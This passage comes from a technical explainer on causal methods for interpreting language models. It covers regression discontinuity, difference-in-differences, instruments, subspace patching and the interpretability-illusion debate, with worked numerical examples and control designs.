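They applied the method to 5,291 ratings of politicians' biographies on a scale from 0 to 100. Military experience raised the rating by an estimated 5.5 points (95 percent confidence interval 2.8 to 8.1), while two earlier methods gave estimates of −2.6 and −67.8. The true effect is unknown, but a drop of 68 points is hard to believe. For the earlier methods, every estimated probability was also below 0.01 or above 0.99. In simulations, the new method had less bias than its competitors when the feature was distinct from the confounders, but every method did badly when the two overlapped in meaning. This overlap may make doubt a hard case, since a sentence about disagreement among historians both expresses doubt and adds content.

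The method also assumes that the model generated the text without random sampling, but natural pairs from one prompt exist only because of sampling. To get around this for existing texts, Imai and Nakamura propose having the model repeat each text word for word at temperature 0 and using the state from the repetition.

In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) generate texts that vary mainly in one concept and then remove that concept from the control variables. To vary the concept, they steer the model by adding a vector to its internal state as it writes. The vectors come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's states into more interpretable features, such as insults or Marxism.

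The texts still need adjustment because steering towards insults can change the model's position as well as its tone. In one example, the model had to reply, as a council member, to a speaker who wanted to ban leaf blowers. Without steering, it supported the ban. With moderate steering, it politely raised objections, and with stronger steering, it called the speaker's advocacy irrelevant.

Feldman and colleagues measured how strongly each text expressed the concept and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. They used embeddings as controls, but a text's group could be predicted almost perfectly from its embedding. They tried two remedies. The first subtracts from each number in the embedding the value predicted from the text's group, which is roughly the group's average. The second drops the single direction in which the embeddings vary most, because it contained much of the information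 about the concept. They then simulated outcomes with a true effect of 5 and measured the average size of the bias.

| Model that wrote the texts | Full embedding | Group averages subtracted | Main direction dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.25 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.89 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.08 | 1.58 | 1.13 |

With the full embedding, the bias was nearly as large as the effect. Subtracting averages and dropping the main direction each removed most of that bias. These results exclude concepts that responded poorly to steering. For those concepts in Qwen, the average bias was 379 after subtracting averages and 0.8 after dropping the main direction.

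The simulation probably makes the method look better than it is, because Feldman and colleagues built the outcomes from the controls that remained after the subtraction. A difference between the groups in a confounder's average therefore could not affect the simulated outcomes, though it could affect outcomes in real data. In the table of 200 answers, 80 percent of the doubtful answers are long, compared with 20 percent of the confident ones. Subtracting each group's average makes both averages zero, so the regression has no difference in average length to adjust for and its estimate returns to the raw 36 points.

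Feldman and colleagues prove that the bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ is how much the other features still differ between the groups after adjustment, and L is how strongly the outcome responds to those features. Subtracting averages restores overlap but doesn't make δ small. A researcher who suspects that steering changed the length or the position taken should measure that feature separately and keep it as an ordinary control.

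### Cutoffs

These methods all depend on describing the confounders well. A natural experiment depends on this much less because it uses an event or rule that changes the feature of interest but not the confounders.

A regression discontinuity compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to estimate how a model's predictions change when a string of letters such as "hello" is a single token instead of two. Simply comparing strings that are tokens with strings that aren't would be misleading, because the software that builds a vocabulary favours frequent strings. The software ranks candidate tokens and stops at a preset number, such as 32,000. Candidates just before and just after that cutoff should be nearly alike, except that only the earlier ones become tokens.

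The researchers fitted a line through the model's log-probabilities for 5,000 candidates around the cutoff and measured the jump at the cutoff. In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 for strings just outside. This difference of 2.88 means that being a single token made a string about 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the jump was about 1, which made a string about 2.7 times as probable.

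This design requires a cutoff chosen without regard to the outcome, and nothing else relevant can change at that cutoff. It also needs many cases near the cutoff. Lesci and colleagues' estimates were unstable with fewer than 500 candidates and stable with at least 1,000 on each side. The estimated effect strictly applies only near the cutoff.

Lesci and colleagues compared probabilities rather than patching, but a patching study could also use a cutoff if a rule changed the text on one side of it. Suppose a company's software adds a cautious sentence to any answer that scores above 0.5 on an automatic test of uncertainty. Answers scoring 0.49 and 0.51 should be similar apart from that sentence, so a researcher could patch from both kinds and compare the results. The difference would measure the effect of the added sentence, including the effect of making the answer longer.

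A researcher's own labelling threshold doesn't create a jump in doubt that can be measured. If answers are labelled doubtful when their score exceeds 0.5, an answer scoring 0.51 gets a different label from one scoring 0.49, even though it is only slightly more doubtful. Most answers sampled from one prompt involve no other rule that switches doubt on or off.

### Before and after, with a comparison group

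A difference-in-differences design compares the change in one group with the change in another group over the same period. In an earlier study, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used it to measure how much a model memorizes from its training text. A model gets better at predicting a passage after training on it, but it also improves on passages it has never seen. The researchers therefore calculated

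memorization = change for passages in the training batch − change for held-out passages

If the log-probability of the trained passages rises from −100 to −90 while that of the held-out passages rises from −102 to −95, memorization accounts for 10 − 7 = 3 points of the trained passages' increase. The two groups can start at different levels, but this estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that both would have improved equally without training on the batch. It also assumes that the training has no effect before it happens.

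Lesci and colleagues applied this to about 16,300 passages at 96 points in the training of the Pythia models. Larger models memorized more and retained what they memorized for longer, while the smallest, with 70 million parameters, showed no lasting memorization. This study didn't involve patching either.

Suppose some answers about Rome turn doubtful in their third sentence and others stay confident. A researcher could treat the end of the second sentence as "before" and the end of the third as "after", and patch the states from both points in each answer into a fixed target. Subtracting the change in the patch's effect for the confident answers from the change for the doubtful ones would remove any fixed difference between the groups and any effect of position that they share.

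Both assumptions are doubtful here. The state at the end of the second sentence may already lean towards doubt, so the feature could have an effect before it appears in the text. Answers that turn doubtful might also have diverged from the others without the doubt, for example because the second sentence raised a disputed point. A researcher can check whether the groups changed in parallel from the first sentence to the second, but that can't prove the parallel change would have continued. Even if it would have, the estimate combines the effects of everything that differs between the groups' third sentences, including any mention of the plague.

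A difference-in-differences design is better suited to comparing two versions of a model on the same texts. Suppose additional training increases a patch's effect by 12 points on doubtful texts and by 7 on confident ones. Subtracting removes changes that affect all texts equally and leaves 5 points. But if the training also changed how the model handles long texts, and the doubtful texts are longer, those 5 points may reflect length.

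### Sampling noise as an instrument

An instrumental variable is something random that changes the feature of interest and affects the outcome only through that feature. The second requirement is the exclusion restriction. With a valid instrument, the researcher doesn't need to measure the confounders of the feature. The estimate is

effect = change in the outcome ÷ change in the feature

Imai and Nakamura use whether a biography mentions military service as an instrument for whether the reader perceives a military background, after adjusting for the rest of the text. They warn that the exclusion restriction may fail, because the mention could influence readers who don't consciously notice it. They also assume that mentioning service never makes a reader less likely to perceive it. The estimate then applies only to readers whose perception depends on the mention.

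Sampling noise looks like an ideal instrument for natural outputs because it is random by design and it changes whether an answer is doubtful. But it usually fails the exclusion restriction for a feature as broad as doubt. Suppose the draw for one token decides whether a sentence begins with "Historians" or "Gothic". The answer turns out doubtful 80 percent of the time after "Historians" and 20 percent after "Gothic". Patches from the two groups produce open-ended sentences 50 and 20 percent of the time. The instrumental estimate is

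(50 − 20) ÷ (0.8 − 0.2) = 50 percentage points

Suppose that "Historians" also makes the answer 60 percentage points more likely to name a second cause, and that naming one raises the share of open-ended sentences by 40 points. Naming a second cause then accounts for 0.6 × 40 = 24 of the 30 points. The other 6 come from doubt, so the true effect of doubt is 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 points, a fifth of the estimate.

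A new seed for the whole answer would be a worse instrument because it also changes every later choice, and it may make some answers doubtful and others confident. A randomly assigned instruction to be cautious has the first problem too if it also makes answers longer.

The exclusion restriction does hold for a narrower feature, the token itself, because the draw can affect the rest of the answer only through the token it selects. But the token is already random within a shared prefix, so the researcher doesn't need an instrument, and the comparison measures the effect of "Historians" rather than the effect of doubt.

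## Patching fewer dimensions and running control patches

When a researcher copies a whole state from the doubtful answer about Rome into the confident one, they copy everything else in that state along with the doubt. They can try to separate the doubt from the rest afterwards with statistical adjustment, or they can patch only the part of the state that lies along a direction tied to doubt.

### Copying one direction

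If h_T is the target state, h_S is the source state and d is a vector of length 1, the patched state is

h_patched = h_T + [d · (h_S − h_T)] d

The term in brackets is the distance between the two states along d. The patch moves the target by that distance along d and leaves its components orthogonal to d unchanged. To patch a subspace, the researcher repeats this for several mutually orthogonal directions. Shalev Merin's clamp on copied digits is a patch of this kind.

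Suppose a state has only two numbers, one for doubt and one for length. A short confident answer is at (0, 0) and a long doubtful one is at (1, 1). Patching the whole state from the long answer into the short one gives (1, 1). Patching only along the doubt axis gives (1, 0), which adds the doubt but not the length.

A real model's axes aren't labelled, so the researcher has to estimate d. A common estimate is the average state of the doubtful answers minus the average state of the confident ones. In the earlier collection of 200 answers, 80 percent of the doubtful answers were long, compared with 20 percent of the confident ones. The averages are therefore (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.2), and the estimated direction is (1, 0.6) before scaling. The table shows what each patch adds to a short confident target.

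| Source answer | Patch along (1, 0) | Patch along the estimated direction |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful, long | (1, 0) | (1.18, 0.71) |
| Doubtful, short | (1, 0) | (0.74, 0.44) |
| Confident, long | (0, 0) | (0.44, 0.26) |

The estimated direction is also confounded. In the last row, the patch adds doubt even though the source has none, because some of the source's length lies along the estimated direction.

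If a researcher pools answers to many questions, the doubtful ones may come mostly from obscure subjects, and the direction will then partly encode the subject. Taking equal numbers of doubtful and confident answers from each question removes this confound. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, used both designs, estimating sentiment from unrelated positive and negative sentences, and truthfulness from right and wrong answers to the same questions. But all 200 answers about Rome came from one prompt, and the direction still encoded length. Contrasting answers of equal length, or continuations of a shared prefix, would reduce the effect of length.

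A direction that works well isn't necessarily the only one or the right one. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) used seven types of prompt to extract directions for 36 sets of behaviours. The directions for one behaviour differed between prompt types, yet adding them to the model's states worked about equally well. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired states pointed the same way. A researcher can check whether they do before patching, but they would also point the same way if every pair shared the same confound.

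Such directions often affect other behaviours too. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models and scored 67 behaviours. Depending on the model, 33 to 50 percent of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. The main pattern was a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, which makes it harder to separate doubt from length.

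Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Overlap between the two steering directions can't fully explain these effects, because it is the same whichever one is steered. The opposite signs probably come from how later layers process the change.

### How a patch can wake a dormant path

Even if a patch along one direction produces exactly the expected answer, the model may not normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values, and returns x:

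- hidden state = (x, 0, x)
- output = 0 × first value + 2 × second value + 1 × third value

The first value is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output.

Suppose a researcher patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2:

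1. The source state is (5, 0, 5) and the target state is (1, 0, 1), so they differ by (4, 0, 4).
2. The distance between them along the chosen direction is 4/√2, and all of it comes from the disconnected value.
3. Moving the target that far along the direction adds (2, 2, 0), which switches on the dormant value.
4. The patched state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output matches the source run, even though the patch did not change the value that normally carries x. Patching only the disconnected value or only the dormant value would leave the output at 1.

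Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it produces the desired answer. Using the gift sentences, they looked for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. They searched the eighth MLP layer, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and the residual stream just after it. This MLP has 3,072 internal values but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected.

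| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

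A fall of more than 100 percent means that the model scored the other name higher on average. The MLP direction seems to matter, but patching the whole MLP does not have the same effect. Most of the direction's effect also depends on a part that cannot influence the output by itself. In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. Every part of the residual stream connects to some later layer, so the researchers removed the part that three name-mover heads don't read.

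The directions worked on new names and sentence templates, so ordinary overfitting probably doesn't explain their effect. An effective direction could be found in the MLP even after its weights were replaced with random numbers, so finding one is weak evidence about what the MLP had learned.

### The reply and what followed

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include some of DAS's developers, disputed this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these patches as discoveries about how networks spread information across many values. Later layers usually ignore some of the normal variation in a state, so even a good direction can fail the test of removing its disconnected part. In the small network, removing that part from the third value's direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives 1.8 instead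 of 5.

That result depends on using the shortened vector without rescaling it. The projection formula requires a vector of length 1, and when the vector is rescaled to that length, the patch gives 5 again. But the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs instead of one.

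Wu and colleagues also argue that flipping 4.2 percent of answers amounts to finding nothing, since GPT-2 small gets over 90 percent of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that removes half of the logit difference can matter without flipping many answers. They also concede that in the small network, the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" depend on the choice of axes. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

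Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn the comparison with the whole state into a general check. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, they prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching orthogonal directions add up to the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the other directions' combined effect is in the opposite direction.

In their example, the state changes by (1, 0) and the output depends equally on both coordinates. Patching the whole state changes the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by 1.21, and patching along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.21. The extra 0.21 comes from moving the second coordinate, which was the same in both runs. If the output depended only on that coordinate, patching the whole state would do nothing, but patching along the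 direction halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) would still change the output by 0.5, again through the dormant path.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching a direction trained with DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites in six small models. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the directions to match the effect of the whole state instead of to maximize the probability of the source's answer. Patching untrained difference-in-means directions had about 0.88 times the effect of patching the whole state. These directions can still inherit confounds, but they are much less likely to exaggerate an effect in this way.

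This excess is a separate problem from confounding. In sentence pairs that changed a noun along with its number, such as "senators" to "minister", the typical effect of DAS was 1.17 to 2.09 times that of changing the whole input, depending on the model. In pairs that changed only the number, the range was 1.20 to 2.14. A researcher who removes every confound can therefore still get an inflated result.

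Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state beside that of patching any learned direction. If patching the whole state has no effect at a site, a learned direction's success there isn't evidence that the model uses the site. Natural pairs complicate this check because the whole state also carries the co-varying features. If doubt raises the score by 4 and length lowers it by 1, patching the whole state raises the score by 3, while patching doubt alone correctly raises it by 4. The check can also miss an illusion whose effect is no larger than the whole state's, as in the three-value network, where both patches give 5.

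### Control patches

A control patch tests an alternative explanation for an effect. Suppose a patch from the doubtful answer makes the confident answer doubtful, and the researcher believes the patch carried doubt. If that is correct, each control below has a predictable result.

| Control patch | Expected effect | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| From one confident answer into another | None | Any foreign state makes the answer doubtful |
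| From a short doubtful answer about another subject | Similar to the original | The effect needs the source's length, wording or facts |
| From a long confident answer that mentions the plague and the coinage | None | Length or those facts cause the effect |
| Along random directions, with a change of the same size | Little | Any change of that size would do |
| At random positions | Little | The position doesn't matter |

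Patching between runs with the same outcome also provides a baseline. Akarlar, for example, patched from one hallucinated run into another. Only repairs above the rate in this control are evidence that the content of a correct run helps.

A weak effect is hardest to interpret when the source shares only the doubt with the original source. Its state comes from an answer about another subject, so the effect could be weak because doubt wasn't responsible or because the state doesn't fit the text about Rome. A source that shares only the co-varying features gives a clearer result. If patching from the long confident answer produces as much doubt as patching from the doubtful one, the original patch is no evidence that doubt was responsible.

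Random directions are an easy control to beat because a state has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a random direction barely overlaps with any direction the model uses. When Ong and colleagues steered along random directions, scores changed by only about 0.007 points. A harder control uses the difference between two randomly chosen confident answers, because that difference occurs among the model's own outputs.

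The researcher also has to decide how to measure whether two changes are the same size. Two changes of equal length in a state can shift the output by very different amounts, so Kaneko and colleagues compared their interventions at equal shifts in the model's output probabilities. The same comparison here would show whether the doubt direction adds more doubt than a random one when both shift the output probabilities by the same total amount.

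Comparing the chosen direction with one random direction isn't enough. With 19 random directions, a chosen direction that was no better than random would have only a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest effect. For a fair comparison, random positions should come from parts of the text where the two runs can differ, as in the experiment by Im and colleagues.

### Crossed patches

In the earlier score, aZ + bB + cZB, c is the extra effect that doubt (Z) and the co-varying features (B) have only in combination. We can separate a, b and c by patching Z alone, B alone, and both together into a target that has neither. A patch that carries both isn't enough by itself.

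| a, b, c | Patch Z | Patch B | Patch both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The effect of patching Z is a, the effect of patching B is b, and

c = effect of both − effect of Z − effect of B

The patches can interact even when the features in the text don't. Models rescale a state before passing it to a layer, so two changes made together can have less effect than the sum of their separate effects. This would make c negative even if doubt and length didn't interact.

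The calculation needs patches that carry one feature without the other, and these are harder to make when the features' directions aren't at right angles. Suppose doubt moves the state by (1, 0) and length moves it by (0.6, 0.8). A source with both features differs from a target with neither by (1.6, 0.8). The projection formula would copy 1.6 along the doubt direction, but 0.6 of that comes from length. The researcher should instead write the difference as one unit of doubt plus one unit of length, and add only the unit of doubt.

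This correction becomes less reliable as the directions get closer. An error in the measured state can grow by a factor of 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. The factor is 1.25 in this example but about 7 for directions with a cosine similarity of 0.99.

If doubt and length always occur together in the sampled answers, the researcher can estimate only their combined direction, and a patch along it gives only a + b + c. New answers with one feature but not the other would solve this, unless the model represents both features along the same direction at that site. In that case, the researcher can try another layer or position, or report the joint effect.

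### Discovery followed by confirmation

Natural outputs can suggest which features to test, even when they can't show what those features do. The features still need to be tested directly, because those that look important often have little effect. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, used a sparse autoencoder to find features in GPT-2 small that responded strongly to particular names in the gift sentences. Switching one off lowered the preference for the right name by about 0.7 logits, from an average of 3.73. With fifteen switched off together, the model was still correct on 98 percent of prompts. The more selective features tended to have weaker effects (r = −0.56). Backup components may have compensated for the features that were switched off, so the result doesn't show that those features have no function.

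In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) give a good example of how to combine the two steps. They asked why language models solve more problems in English than in languages with less training data, such as Thai or Korean. For discovery, they collected problems that a model solved in English but not in the other language, and compared its written reasoning in the two languages. At each token, they recorded which sparse autoencoder feature was most active. They kept features that were the most active at some token in the successful English reasoning but never in the failed reasoning. They then dropped the most common half of these, which often reflected general writing patterns, and the rarest tenth.

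These comparisons are heavily confounded because every English example is correct and every example in the other language is wrong. Song and colleagues therefore treated the features only as candidates. To test these, they strengthened the features while the model reasoned in the other language and suppressed them while it reasoned in English. They also ran both tests with the same number of random features. The table gives Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on 311 mathematics problems. Without intervention, it scored 56.91 percent in English.

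| Intervention | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.23% | 49.20% | 48.23% |
| Strengthen the chosen features | 49.20% | 52.41% | 51.77% |
| Strengthen random features | 47.80% | 46.84% | 52.30% |
| Apply the chosen change in reverse | 46.62% | 47.27% | 46.95% |
| English: suppress the features chosen for this language | 54.02% | 50.16% | 52.09% |
| English: suppress random features | 55.16% | 55.09% | 55.52% |

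Strengthening the chosen features closed 11 percent of the gap to English for Thai, 42 percent for Korean and 41 percent for Vietnamese. Only the Korean result clearly supports Song and colleagues' conclusion that the random features failed to reproduce this pattern. In Vietnamese, random features did slightly better than the chosen ones, and the gain in Thai amounts to three problems.

The suppression results are more consistent. Suppressing the chosen features lowered English accuracy by 2.9 to 6.8 points, compared with 1.4 to 1.8 points for random features. This difference is better evidence that the features contribute to reasoning in English than that they explain the gap between languages.

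Another possible explanation is that the intervention made the model switch to English. Song and colleagues found that the output language hardly changed in most settings. Of the 28 features chosen for Korean, 25 were active in both languages. The other three responded to the English words "of", "the" and "to", so the selection had included a few features of the language itself.

The researchers chose the features using the benchmark's right and wrong answers, so a stricter test would use problems left out of the selection. It would also use many random sets of features, to show how often they match a gain like the one in Vietnamese. In a study of doubt, researchers could choose the direction from half of the answers about Rome, then run the crossed and control patches on the other half.
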